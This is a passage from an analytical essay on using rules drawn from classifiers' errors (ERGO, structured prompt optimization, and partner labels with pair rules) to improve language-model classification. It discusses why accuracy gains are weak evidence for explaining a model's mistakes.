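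It is also hard to predict when such rules will help. Cui and colleagues proposed that ERGO works best when most errors involve a few pairs of labels, then tried it on six further datasets. It was not the best method on any of them, including the three where errors were concentrated in this way. On IMDB reviews, it reached 92.8%, compared with 93.9% for the 20 examples. They suggest that the model could already tell positive from negative, so there was no hidden convention to discover. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

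Rules can also improve a model that did not make the original errors. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 used prompts that ERGO had developed from Sonnet's mistakes, its average accuracy rose from 74.1% to 82.9%, compared with 82.4% for prompts developed from its own mistakes. The rules evidently contain task information that both models lacked, so their success is poor evidence about how either model works internally.

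In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) build a rulebook from two kinds of error. If a rule gives a wrong label, a language model adds an exception to it. If no rule applies and the default label is wrong, the model writes a new rule. The program then keeps the set of rules that scores best on validation data, with a small penalty for each rule.

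One of their tasks was to predict from hospital records whether a patient would be readmitted. The rulebook raised the average F1 over the labels from 0.517 to 0.597, but a separate score for explanation quality rose only from 3.58 to 3.65. They then trained a smaller model on explanations that a larger one had written with access to the rulebook. This raised the quality score to 4.29, but F1 only to 0.620. Predictions and explanations improved largely at different steps, so an improvement in one is a poor measure of improvement in the other.

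### Rules for confused pairs of labels

*From Confusion to Clarity* (Gupta, Giri and Talur, 2026) describes a method for tasks with a hundred or more similar labels. It builds on a system in which a program selects the ten labels closest in meaning to a text and a language model chooses one of them. The method uses the model's past errors in two ways. It adds "partner" labels to the list, so that if the model has often confused women's Western wear with women's ethnic wear, both appear whenever either does. It also adds written rules for distinguishing the labels in such a pair.

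A language model is asked which signal in each misclassified text points to the right label rather than the wrong one. It then condenses its answers into a single rule. The question is about the text and the two labels, so the rule isn't meant to explain why the classifier chose wrongly.

Gupta and colleagues measured the two additions separately. The table shows Qwen3-32B's average F1 over all labels at the finest level of each dataset.

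| Dataset | Ten closest labels | With partners | With rules | With both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flipkart (products) | 66.7 | 74.2 | 68.8 | 76.7 |
| WOS (academic papers) | 53.4 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 57.7 |
| LEDGAR (contract clauses) | 54.3 | 58.3 | 55.9 | 58.9 |

On Flipkart, the full method gained 10 points, but 7.5 of these came from partner labels alone. Finding partners requires counting which labels the model confuses, but no explanation of the errors. The correct label was often missing from the original list, and no rule could have helped the model choose it. For academic papers, the rules accounted for the entire gain. If Gupta and colleagues had reported only the full method's results, readers could have credited the rules with all three improvements.

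The method helped even when many of the recorded errors were false. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues replaced half of Flipkart's training labels with random wrong ones before looking for errors. The original model had made 3,564 errors on about 12,300 training texts, or 29%. With half the labels replaced, about 55% of the recorded errors would be correct predictions marked wrong because of a false label. The full method still scored 70.1, 3.4 points above the model without partners or rules, so an improvement evidently doesn't require most of the recorded errors to be genuine. However, the most frequent pairs were probably still real, because real confusions recur and random ones are spread across many pairs, and partner labels may have produced much of the gain.

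Gupta and colleagues state that gains in classification do not establish that individual rules are correct. They therefore reviewed 50 Flipkart rules themselves. On average, they accepted 87.3% and rejected the rest as wrong, misleading, incomplete or unhelpful, even though the system had improved by 10 points. They checked whether each rule separates two product categories, which a rule can do perfectly without explaining the model's original mistake.

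Ordinary training works better for developers with plenty of clean labels. On Flipkart, a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 81.7 and the full method scored 76.7. But with a tenth of the training data, RoBERTa fell to 31.8, while the method with partners and rules reached 70.2.

### From a repair to its cause

Retraining a classifier is an imprecise test of an explanation for its errors because it produces a different classifier. Suppose one classifier ignores the word "hardly" and another always treats it as a sign of a negative opinion. Both might improve after training on 200 varied reviews that contain the word. The improvement would show that the reviews were useful, but the developer still wouldn't know which fault the original classifier had.

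A failed repair is also ambiguous, because the diagnosis may still be correct. RoBERTa may have lacked knowledge about American states, and the extra Wikipedia sentences may have been a poor way to teach it. The developer would need to check that the repair had supplied the missing knowledge before rejecting the diagnosis.

The evidence is stronger if a narrow repair changes exactly the cases the explanation covers. For example, TREC has an odd convention of labelling questions about companies and other organisations "human beings". Claude tended to label them "entities" until ERGO added a rule about this, which corrected more than 25 test questions. Compared with the 20-example prompt, ERGO's accuracy was 5.5 points higher on questions labelled "human beings" but 3.4 points lower on locations and 4.4 points lower on abbreviations. A general improvement in the prompt would not obviously produce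 this pattern.

Even so, ERGO had rewritten the entire prompt, and the 20 examples without any rule achieved nearly the same overall accuracy on TREC (89.3% against 90.0%). A cleaner test would add only the sentence about organisations to the original prompt, then replace it with an equally long sentence about something else. If the first sentence corrected the answers about organisations and the second did not, the analyst could conclude that the missing convention had caused those errors, but the test would not show how the model used the sentence to reach its new answers.
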